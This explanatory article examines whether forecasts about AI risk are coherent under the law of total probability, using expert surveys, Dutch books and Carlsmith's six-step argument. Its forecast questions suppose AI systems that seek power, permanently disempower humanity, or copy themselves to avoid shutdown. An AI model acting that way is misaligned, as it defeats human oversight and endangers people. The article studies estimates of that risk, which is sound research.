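# Incoherence between conditional and unconditional AI forecasts

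## What does it mean for conditional and unconditional forecasts to contradict each other?

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome A on the supposition that some other event B turns out true. Mathematicians write it P(A|B) and read it as "the probability of A given B". An unconditional forecast, P(A), carries no supposition about B. The law of total probability connects the two:

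P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not-B) × P(A|not-B)

The overall probability of A is an average of its probability if B happens and its probability if B doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is: P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not-B)(1 − P(B)). Anyone who states P(A), P(B), P(A|B) and P(A|not-B) has therefore given P(A) twice, once directly and once through the other three numbers. If the two values differ, the forecasts contradict each other. Probability theorists call such a set of numbers incoherent, meaning that they could not all belong to a single probability distribution.

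Expert surveys and forecasting websites both produce conditional forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity in the next century. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) outlines the method, which is to ask people many conditional questions about one outcome and then compare which conditions matter most to each person. Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes conditional pairs, which are linked questions about P(A|B) and P(A|not-B). An early pair concerned whether the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if machines reached parity with human intelligence by 2040.

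In a conditional market, traders deal in called-off bets, which are bets on A that the seller refunds if B does not happen. The price serves as an estimate of P(A|B). Similarly, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that people routinely read ordinary prediction-market prices as forecasts. Language models also give conditional probabilities when asked. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for an overall probability, the probabilities of the possible conditions, and the conditional probabilities, each in a separate call so that no answer could influence another. His questions were about topics such as inspection logs and the track records of news sources, so his results bear on AI forecasts only by analogy.

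### An example: the licensing law

Let B be the passage, by the end of 2028, of a law that requires a licence to develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). Let A be a serious AI accident by the end of 2030. An invented forecaster gives these numbers:

- P(B) = 0.30
- P(A|B) = 0.10
- P(A|not-B) = 0.20
- P(A) = 0.25

Out of 100 equally likely futures, the law passes in 30, and a tenth of those (3) contain an accident. It fails to pass in the other 70, and a fifth of those (14) contain an accident. That makes 17 futures with an accident, so the recomposed forecast, the value of P(A) computed from the other three numbers, is 0.17. The forecaster said 0.25, which would require 25 futures with an accident, 8 more than the other three numbers allow. The gap (stated minus recomposed) is 0.08.

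The conditional difference, P(A|B) minus P(A|not-B), is −0.10 here. Interpreting this difference as the law's effect, as readers tend to do, adds a further and riskier claim, because an accident in 2027 might itself lead to the law.

### Two tests

The range test does not require a value for P(B). P(A) is a weighted average of P(A|B) and P(A|not-B), so it must lie between them. In the example, P(A) must be between 0.10 and 0.20, so 0.25 is too high. The forecaster cannot fix this by changing her probability that the law passes, because even if she were certain it would fail, her conditional forecast would put the probability of the accident at 0.20.

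Now suppose she had said P(A) = 0.12. That passes. But there is only one value of P(B) that turns conditional forecasts of 0.10 and 0.20 into 0.12, and a reader can solve for it:

P(B) = (P(A|not-B) − P(A)) / (P(A|not-B) − P(A|B)) = (0.20 − 0.12) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.80

An overall forecast of 0.12 fits her conditional forecasts only if the law is 80% likely, and she put it at 30%. The second test is to recompose P(A) from her conditional forecasts and the stated P(B), then subtract the result from the stated P(A). Here the gap is 0.12 − 0.17 = −0.05. The range test detects only contradictions that no value of P(B) could remove. Recomposition also detects contradictions that a different P(B) would remove, but it requires a forecast of P(B).

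The range test is stricter when the conditional difference is smaller. If the forecaster thought the law barely mattered and gave 0.19 and 0.20, her P(A) would have to fall between them, a range of one percentage point. If she gave 0.02 and 0.60, almost any P(A) she was likely to give would pass.

Some gaps come from rounding. Suppose the forecaster rounds every answer to the nearest five points. The original numbers most favorable to her would then be P(A) = 0.225 and P(B) = 0.275, with conditional forecasts of 0.125 and 0.225. These just pass the range test, because P(A) is no higher than the larger conditional forecast. But the recomposed forecast is just under 0.20, which still leaves a gap of nearly 0.03.

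Percentage points also measure discrepancies poorly for rare outcomes, and many of the AI outcomes people worry about are rare. A stated probability of 0.02 is only one percentage point above a recomposed probability of 0.01, but it is twice as large. Potash instead measures the discrepancy in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because on that scale a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%.

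### When one conditional forecast is missing

Some surveys ask for P(A), P(B) and P(A|B) and leave out P(A|not-B). Neither test above will then work. What remains is a pair of bounds, which follow from letting the missing number take its extreme values. If A is impossible without B, only the first term of the law is left. If A is certain without B, the whole of P(not-B) comes on top. Hence:

P(B) × P(A|B) ≤ P(A) ≤ P(B) × P(A|B) + 1 − P(B)

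Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, illustrate this with the example of Dr Adler, who has a 50% chance of sending her paper to one journal and an 80% chance of acceptance if she does. Otherwise she will send it to a journal nobody knows anything about. The probability that the paper is accepted somewhere must lie between 0.40 and 0.90, and any value in that interval is coherent.

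In the licensing law example, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.73. Both 0.25 and 0.12 fall well inside it, so a survey that had skipped the fourth question would have missed both contradictions. The interval is 1 − P(B) wide, so the test is weak for conditions that forecasters think unlikely. For a rare outcome, the test mostly catches forecasts that fall below the lower bound. A forecaster who put the overall probability of the accident at 0.02 would fail, because the futures with a law already contribute 0.03.

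Any three of the numbers imply a value for the fourth. A stated P(A) of 0.25 implies P(A|not-B) = (0.25 − 0.03) / 0.70, or about 0.31. That is a valid probability, so the first three numbers don't contradict each other. The contradiction appears only when the forecaster gives P(A|not-B) as 0.20, so an extra question can reveal incoherence that the earlier ones missed. Andrews and Sarkar make the general point about their own measure of incoherence, which can rise but never fall as the researcher adds events to the set.

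A different set of three forecasts allows an exact check. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a test that uses P(B), P(A|B) and the probability that both A and B happen. This last probability must equal the product of the other two, which is 0.03 in the example.

### The sure loss

The classic explanation of why contradictory forecasts are a problem comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as prices for bets. In de Finetti's definition, as given in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014), the conditional forecast P(A|B) is the price at which the forecaster thinks it fair either to buy or to sell a called-off bet on A, meaning one that is void unless B happens.

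Suppose a bettor trades with the original forecaster, whose P(A) is 0.25, at her own prices. Each bet pays 1 if it wins. The bettor sells her a bet on A for 0.25 and buys both called-off bets from her, one for 0.10 and one for 0.20. The table shows the bettor's gain or loss in each of the four possible outcomes.

| Bettor's trade | Law, accident | Law, no accident | No law, accident | No law, no accident |
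|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells A at 0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Buys A-if-B at 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys A-if-not-B at 0.20 | 0 | 0 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The bettor gains 0.15 if the law passes and 0.05 if it does not, whether or not there is an accident. He does not need to know how likely she thinks the law is to pass, and the range test does not use that probability either.

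For the forecaster who says 0.12 he reverses the trades, and this time they do not quite suffice. Buying A at 0.12 and selling the two called-off bets brings in 0.08 if there is no law but costs him 0.02 if there is one. He needs a bet on the law as well, and her price for that is 0.30. A tenth of a unit is enough:

| Bettor's trade | Law, accident | Law, no accident | No law, accident | No law, no accident |
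|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys A at 0.12 | +0.88 | −0.12 | +0.88 | −0.12 |
| Sells A-if-B at 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells A-if-not-B at 0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Buys 0.10 units of B at 0.30 | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Total | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The guaranteed 0.05 is the size of the gap, and that is no accident. If the bettor trades one unit of each bet on A and evens out the result with a bet on B as large as the conditional difference, his sure gain always equals the gap. (In the first case, selling 0.10 units of B would turn his 0.15 and 0.05 into a flat 0.08.)

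Philosophers call such a set of trades a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that prices breaking the rules of probability always allow a set of bets with a guaranteed loss for one side. It also sets out the converse, that prices obeying the rules never allow such a set, at least when the number of bets is finite.

De Finetti's second argument uses the Brier score instead of a bettor. The score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. As Schervish and colleagues recount, he showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some other set scores better whatever happens. Suppose a rival keeps P(B) at 0.30 and gives the accident a probability of 0.21 overall, 0.14 with the law and 0.24 without it. If each conditional forecast is scored only when its condition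 comes true, the rival's total score is lower than the original forecaster's by 0.0088 if the law passes and by 0.0008 if it does not, whether or not the accident happens. These improvements are tiny, but they require no further knowledge of AI.

Real forecasters can decline to bet, and whoever takes the other side of the trades is sure to gain, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that losing money cannot be what is wrong with incoherence. It prefers a reading that goes back to Ramsey, who wrote that an incoherent person's choice would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Critics object that this reading still assumes that beliefs commit people to prices, and that someone who overlooks a subtle logical truth may be incoherent without being unreasonable. The second objection is weaker here because the logic is one line of arithmetic. Ramsey's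 point also matters in practice, since an official who asks this forecaster for the risk of an accident gets 25%, while one who asks about the two scenarios and averages them gets 17%.

### Coherent numbers can all be wrong

Passing every test shows only that forecasts are consistent with each other, not that they are accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent but certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. Similarly, suppose someone gives the licensing law a 0.90 probability of passing, and the accident a probability of 0.01 if it passes and 0.02 if it doesn't, and therefore 0.011 overall. A bettor can't use these forecasts to guarantee a profit, even if the accident probabilities are too low.

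A contradiction means there is an error somewhere. Potash notes that the distance between a direct forecast and a recomposed one is at most the sum of their distances from the truth. If the gap is 0.08, then at least one of the two is off by at least 0.04 from the probability the evidence supports, but the gap alone doesn't show which.

The contradiction also doesn't show which judgment to revise. Our forecaster could lower P(A) to 0.17. She could also keep it at 0.25 and raise either the risk without the law from 0.20 to about 0.31 or the risk with the law from 0.10 to about 0.37. In the last case, the law would be associated with more accidents instead of fewer. All three revisions are coherent, but they give conditional differences that vary in both size and direction.

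Coherence constrains P(A|B) least when B is unlikely. Schervish and colleagues observe that it places no restriction on P(A|B) when a forecaster gives B zero probability. At P(B) = 0.01 it places hardly any, since moving P(A|B) from 0 to 1 shifts the P(A) computed from the conditional forecasts by only one percentage point.

### What has to match before the comparison

The law of total probability applies to one set of events and one state of opinion. Two published forecasts can contradict each other only if four things are the same in both.

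For the forecasts to contradict each other, "serious AI accident" must mean the same thing in every question. If the threshold is a hundred deaths in one question and a billion dollars of damage in another, the forecasts are about different outcomes and don't contradict each other. The two conditions must also cover every possibility. "Congress passes the law by 2028" and "Congress votes the law down by 2028" don't, because the bill may still be in committee. Any hidden assumption, such as that no major war comes first, must also be the same in every question.

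**Deadline.** An accident by 2030 and an accident by 2035 are different outcomes, and the second is at least as likely as the first. The same goes for the deadline for passing the law.

Conditional and unconditional forecasts contradict each other only if the forecaster holds them at the same time. A forecaster who said 0.25 in spring and gave her conditional forecasts in autumn may have learned something in between. Even a few minutes can matter. Molly describes an expert who first puts an outcome at about 10%, then estimates its probability if a related event happens and if it doesn't, and finds that the two estimates combine to give 13%. She treats the inconsistency as a sign that the related event was worth thinking about. The expert has changed his mind if he now drops the 10%, and has contradicted himself only if he goes on asserting both numbers.

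One person's P(A) can contradict another person's conditional forecasts without either person being incoherent, because the two may just disagree. A contradiction in a crowd's forecasts may also reflect disagreement if different people answered the different questions.

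## How often do individual forecasters contradict themselves about AI?

The most direct evidence comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues checked 647 sets of forecasts about an AI catastrophe for contradictions and discarded 13 (about 2%). That percentage can't serve as a general rate, because the researchers counted failures only after asking people to correct them, and about half of the participants gave forecasts that could rarely fail the test.

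The forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023. Of the 22 participants, eleven were skeptical of AI risk and eleven were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each participant gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (U), meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also gave forecasts about 37 possible earlier signs, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. These included a war between major powers and a finding by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

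For each sign C, the researchers asked for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C). They calculated P(U|not-C) from those three numbers and looked for results that could not be probabilities, so their check was the three-number bound. A set of answers failed if P(C) × P(U|C) was larger than P(U).

When a set failed, the researchers asked the participant to revise it. Six sets stayed impossible because the participant declined or the new numbers also failed. Seven others were possible but implied that, without the sign, the probability of a catastrophe was either 0% or 100%. The researchers assumed these were mistakes and dropped them too. Counting only the impossible sets, the rate is 6 in 647, or 0.9%.

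Rosenberg and colleagues think 2% is what to expect from competent people who made a few honest mistakes. They concede that some sets may have passed by luck, since even random guesses are sometimes coherent. A set of three numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 passes half the time, because the permitted interval for P(U) is 1 − P(C) wide and P(C) averages one half. The participants did far better, though they had a second try.

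### Why 2% is not the general rate

Rosenberg and colleagues do not report how many sets failed before revision. The published figure of six excludes any sets that participants repaired when asked, so at least six sets failed at first, and the true number could be much higher.

The participants were also unusual. The researchers chose skeptics who had written high-quality rationales in an earlier tournament, and concerned participants whom they expected to communicate well. They paid both groups by the hour and arranged moderated calls between them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants also received material on how the researchers would use the conditional forecasts to score each sign. Few people who answer a survey about AI have had this much practice. But 33 of the 37 signs were "flash" questions, on which the researchers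 suggested spending about ten minutes, so slow, careful work doesn't fully explain the low failure rate.

Each participant contributed about 29 of the 647 sets on average, so the sets are not independent trials, and one careless person could account for all six failures.

The largest problem is that the test catches skeptics more easily than concerned participants. A forecaster passes if P(U|C) is no higher than P(U) divided by P(C), so a sign with a 20% chance of appearing can multiply the risk by at most five. With such a sign, a skeptic who puts the catastrophe at 0.1% fails by giving any P(U|C) above 0.5%. A concerned participant who puts it at 25% can't fail, because five times that risk is 125%.

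The table applies this limit to five of the signs, using the two groups' median starting forecasts for U (25% and 0.1%). "None" means every answer passes.

| Sign | Concerned: median P(C) | Limit on P(U given C) | Median answer | Skeptics: median P(C) | Limit on P(U given C) | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds self-copying AI that avoids shutdown | 25% | none | 25% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
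| War between major powers | 11.5% | none | 40% | 2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 83% | 28% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 31% | 21% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Experts expect technology capable of causing extinction | 40% | 63% | 25% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.75% |

On 24 of the 37 signs, a concerned participant with the group's median P(C) and a P(U) of 25% could not have given an impossible answer, while a skeptic with the skeptics' median P(C) and P(U) could have given one on all 37.

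In the last row, the skeptics' median answer of 0.75% is above the limit, even though there were no failures among the sets of answers the researchers kept. This can happen because each median may come from a different person. The medians show where the test had power but not which forecasters failed it.

Forecasts well inside the limits can still hide a contradiction. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant with a P(U) of 25% who gives a sign a 20% chance of appearing and would lower the risk to 6.2% if it did. These numbers imply a risk of 29.7% if the sign does not appear. If the researchers had asked for that number too, and the participant had answered 25%, thinking that the absence of the sign would change nothing, the recomposed forecast would be 21.2%, nearly four percentage points below the participant's P(U). This mistake is easy to make, and the study could not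 have detected it because the researchers filled in the missing number with whatever value made the forecasts coherent.

### Expecting to change one's mind

Four of the 13 discarded sets came from one question about whether superforecasters as a group would change their views on AI risk. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, so they were partly predicting changes in their own views.

The law of total probability also applies to such predictions. A forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already contributes the full 0.1% to the average.

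One skeptic, Participant 21, noticed a contradiction of this kind without being prompted by a coherence check. The participant's initial forecast was 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. On a call, the participant asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change this forecast. The answer was maybe 50%, and the change would almost certainly be upward. The participant then saw what they called "the obvious", that the forecast might already be too low, and raised it tenfold.

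That change was in the right direction, because if the forecast stays at one in 100 million in half of the possible futures and rises in the other half, its average must be above one in 100 million. Participant 21 could also have kept the original forecast and expected it to fall in the futures without an alarming event, since seven quiet years would be mildly reassuring. But this only works for small rises. Even if the forecast fell to zero in the quiet half, it could at most double, on average, in the other half.

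The reasoning doesn't show that ten is the right factor, which depends on how much the forecaster expects the forecast to change. If Participant 21 expected it to rise to one in 10 million in half of the futures and stay the same in the rest, today's forecast would have to be 5.5 in 100 million. The rule also assumes that forecasters will change their minds in response to evidence. A forecaster who expects to give in to social pressure has no reason to raise her forecast in advance.

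Participant 21 later revised the forecast again, to 0.0001%, admitting that there was "very little in the way of logic" behind the number. Rosenberg and colleagues label this second change as downward, but the figures show another tenfold increase. The final forecast was a hundred times the first, though the total increase was only about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

Typing errors matter more with probabilities this small. Participant 22 had entered one in ten million instead of one in a million, and noticed only while updating another question. A P(U) that is ten times too low also makes the highest permitted P(U|C) ten times too low, so one typing error can make forecasts incoherent even when the forecaster's opinions are coherent. Participant 13 revised for a different reason, going from 1.5% to 1% to match a separate step-by-step calculation.

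### Other surveys of AI forecasters

Nobody appears to have published how often individuals contradict themselves on AI questions when asked for all four numbers, so the claim that they often do rests mainly on evidence from other topics. Several AI surveys come close to providing a rate.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest study to a second measurement of how often forecasters contradict themselves. The researchers interviewed 24 people about events that would change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then surveyed eight skilled forecasters and eleven experts about a selection of those events. The survey software compared P(U) with P(C) × P(U|C), where U is extinction and C is the event, and prompted respondents to revise if the numbers were impossible. It prompted only once per question, and the researchers followed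 up on any answers that still failed. Their description of the procedure does not include the number of prompts. That number would not have been an independent measurement, because all eight forecasters had already taken part in the adversarial collaboration.

The interviews provide limited evidence of how forecasters answer before any correction. One of the 24 interviewees gave logically incoherent probabilities for three events, and McCaslin and colleagues left those events out when they averaged how far the interviewees would update. However, the researchers do not describe the error, and not every interviewee gave a full set of numbers.

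Another part of the project collected enough data for a much stricter test. The researchers chose four events and asked the skilled forecasters about all 16 combinations of those events happening or not happening. Exactly one combination must come true, so the 16 conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of the combinations, must average to P(U). This gives forecasters many more chances to contradict themselves than a single sign does. However, the researchers collected these forecasts to diagram the paths to extinction, not to measure coherence.

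*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys of the institute's largest panel of experts, which has 339 members. The main results are unconditional forecasts, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist by 2030. For one question, respondents divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and the average expert gave rapid progress 23%. Because respondents had to make the three answers add up to 100%, the results can't show how often they would otherwise have broken that coherence rule. Since the panel already answers monthly surveys, it would be convenient to ask its members for P(B) and both conditional forecasts alongside P(A).

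Surveys on biological risk do ask for conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. It also asked how various language model capabilities would change that risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert forecast was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if the models reached several hypothetical capabilities.

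If the 0.3% baseline is an unconditional forecast, a person who holds both views can consistently give the new capabilities at most a 20% chance, because 1.5% is five times 0.3%. If the experts instead took "baseline" to mean the risk without the new capabilities, then 0.3% is P(A|not-B) and this limit doesn't apply. The two medians may also come from different people. An audit would have to first settle what the baseline means, then compare each expert's own answers.

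It is even harder for forecasters to contradict themselves in a later survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasters considered a future repeat of a trial on whether language models help people do laboratory work. They predicted that if it found a fivefold benefit, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely as in their unconditional forecast. These forecasts are consistent as long as the fivefold result has a probability of 50% or less.

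The Forecasting Research Institute has published anonymized data and code from the adversarial collaboration. Other researchers could use them to see how close the surviving sets came to the limit, or whether the skeptics came closer than the concerned participants. They could not run the four-number test on this data, because the participants never gave P(U|not-C).

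## Does a chain of conditional steps give the same AI risk as a direct estimate?

A chain of conditional steps doesn't always give the same AI risk as a direct estimate, and a mismatch isn't always a contradiction. A direct estimate usually covers every way a catastrophe could happen, while a chain covers one route to it. The two have to agree only if they cover the same route.

A chain extends the first term of the law of total probability, P(B) × P(A|B), to several conditions in a row. For three steps:

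P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1 and 2)

Each factor is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The steps don't have to be independent. If one step makes a later one more likely, the later step's conditional probability should already include that effect.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six such steps to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is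 power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows his original numbers, the superforecasters' medians from May 2023, and the running product of each set.

| Premise (each supposes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
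| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

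Carlsmith rounds his product to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Modest changes would be enough, since raising both of the 40% premises to 57% would double the product. He calls his estimates unstable and says the premises are not precise enough for a prediction market.

### What the superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, recommended a contract of $231,000 for the review. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them AI experts, answered the questions alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge each other and other superforecasters could join. The May 2023 figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts.

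The group's median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying the medians for the premises. In September, the product of the premise medians had been higher than the median overall forecast, at 0.9% versus 0.3%. Neither mismatch shows that anyone was incoherent, because the medians may come from different people. Testing for incoherence properly requires comparing each person's overall forecast with the product of their own answers on the premises.

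Carlsmith's post links to a spreadsheet with those answers for the September round. Seventeen of the 21 forecasters gave usable numbers for all six premises and the total. Of the other four, one skipped a premise, two gave an unclear total, and one gave two sets of answers that Carlsmith averaged. For 13 of the 17, the total matches the product of their six premise probabilities, apart from rounding. These forecasters may have simply multiplied their answers to get the total, so the match doesn't show that a direct estimate would have given the same result.

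Of the four whose totals differ, one gave premise probabilities that multiply to 2.8% and a total of 5%. Another gave probabilities that multiply to 16% and a total of 12%. The differences were proportionally much larger for the other two, both AI experts. One had a product of 0.007% and a total of 5%, about 700 times as large. The other had a product of 0.4% and a total of 15%.

The two experts may have misread the questions. The first gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall. Those answers make sense as unconditional probabilities of each event, but not as probabilities conditional on all the earlier premises. The second expert's overall estimate also equals their answer on disempowerment. If both experts answered the later questions unconditionally, multiplying their answers counted the earlier steps several times. The first expert declined to publish the review that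 might have settled this.

Forecasters in the survey were also asked to multiply their numbers and say whether the result differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe by 2070 "from worlds where all of 1-6 are true". That wording restricts the direct estimate to the same route as the chain, so anyone who answered yes had contradicted themselves and could not explain the difference by pointing to other ways that AI might cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's post doesn't tally the answers, which are in the forecasters' individual reviews.

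### The multi-stage fallacy

That question came from the objection that multiplying many conditional probabilities tends to make the outcome look too unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

One reason a chain of conditional steps can give a lower risk is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI developers will be careless. If they are careless, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 0.9 chance of happening. If they are careful, each has a 0.5 chance. Before anything has happened, each step has an average chance of 0.7, and if she uses that figure for all six steps, she gets 0.7⁶, or 0.12. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, which is 0.27.

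Multiplying the probabilities is valid, but she mistakenly uses 0.7 for every step. Each step that happens is evidence that the developers are careless, so her conditional probabilities should rise from 0.70 for the first step to 0.88 for the last.

People may also avoid giving very high probabilities. Six steps at 0.7 give 0.12, while six at 0.9 give 0.53, so a moderate change in each answer more than quadruples the result. A forecaster who never goes above 0.8 can't get a result above about 0.26 from six steps, whatever she believes about the outcome. Adding steps can lower the result further. If an analyst splits a step with a probability of 0.8 into two, and the forecaster gives 0.8 to each half out of habit, their combined probability is only 0.64.

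The same habit can exaggerate the risk if the chain describes survival instead. If six things must go right for humanity to survive, and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance, the result is a 12% chance of survival and an 88% chance of catastrophe. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that many things do have to go right for humanity to survive. He used a chain with only three steps to catastrophe, at 85%, 95% and 95%, and put the risk at more than 77%.

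Carlsmith accepts that these biases could affect his estimate. To test for them, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. But he argues that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the probability of such an outcome directly may overlook some of them.

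For example, someone might put the risk of AI disempowering humanity at 10% because she often hears that number. She might also say that power-seeking systems have a 20% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage, and that this damage would have a 10% chance of escalating to disempowerment. Multiplying these gives only 2%. Unless she can name a route to disempowerment that doesn't involve that much damage first, either her direct estimate is too high or one of her estimates for the steps is too low.

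Forecasters differ in how much they trust chains of conditional steps. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments were much use for forecasting. So the skeptics, who gave low direct forecasts, were also less inclined to rely on chains, even though critics say that chains understate the risk.

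Experiments don't settle which method is more accurate. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few studies that compared forecasts built from parts with forecasts made as a whole. Splitting the task helped in some of them, such as one in which people separately forecast the trend, seasonal pattern and random variation in a series, but that task is very different from multiplying the probabilities of one-off events. According to the review, splitting a forecast can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people out. The post suggests a small experiment in which four forecasters would make about 70 forecasts, some by multiplying steps and some directly, which should take them less than six hours.

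### When a higher direct estimate is coherent

Even a perfect chain gives only a lower bound on the total risk. Carlsmith points out that AI could cause a catastrophe without all six of his premises being true. For instance, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even if they had no strong incentive to. In terms of the law of total probability, the product is the first term, and every route outside the chain belongs to the second:

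P(catastrophe) = product of the chain + P(chain fails) × P(catastrophe | chain fails)

If the chain gives 5% and a forecaster's direct estimate is 20%, the other 15 points must come from the remaining 95% of futures, so the risk in futures where at least one premise is false must be about 16%. The forecaster is coherent if she believes this. Carlsmith would not believe it, since he says he would be much less worried if he learned that one or more of his premises were false.

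Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, estimated the risk from Carlsmith's scenario separately from the risk of an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, which is also the total he gave for the scenario, and he put the overall risk at 35–40%. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave probabilities that multiply to 44% and an overall risk of 65%. These figures are consistent only if the risk is 38% in futures where at least one premise is false. But Kokotajlo's review also raised the multi-stage fallacy, so he may instead have thought his conditional probabilities were too low.

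A direct estimate below the product is inconsistent with it, because catastrophes by other routes can only add to the risk. The superforecaster whose probabilities for the premises multiply to 16% can't coherently put the total risk at 12%.

The superforecasters' other answers form a shorter chain. They gave artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks) a 40% chance of existing by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The product is 2.4%, twelve times the product of their six medians. The two results don't contradict each other, because the shorter chain allows 130 more years for the catastrophe. The definitions also differ. Carlsmith notes that the forecasters could technically give APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 and AGI only 40%, but questions whether the definitions differ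 enough to justify that gap.

### The dispute over a 1.6% risk

An essay entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a now-defunct foundation, argued that calculations like Carlsmith's overstate the risk because they ignore uncertainty about each step. The author surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that dropped the 2070 deadline and separated out-of-control AI from AI that someone deliberately tells to end humanity. The respondents' overall estimates roughly matched the products of their own probabilities for the steps. Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages gave a risk of 18.7%.

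The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, but about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The author summarized them with the geometric mean of the odds, which means averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. This gave the headline figure of 1.6%. The ordinary average was much higher, close to the Future Fund's own central estimate of 15%.

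A smaller example shows why the two averages differ. Suppose a chain has two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. Their ordinary average is 3.2%, but the geometric mean of their odds is about 1%. The 10.89% product accounts for most of the ordinary average but has much less effect on the geometric mean.

Critics in the comments objected that the probability of a catastrophe has to be the ordinary average of the possible risk levels, weighted by how likely each one is. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that an event's probability is 70% and a 60% chance that it is 45%, then her probability for the event is 55%. This is the law of total probability again, with the possible risk levels as the conditions. One critic noted that the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the essay's simulations. Those simulations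 alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the total, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%, even if the risk is zero in all the others.

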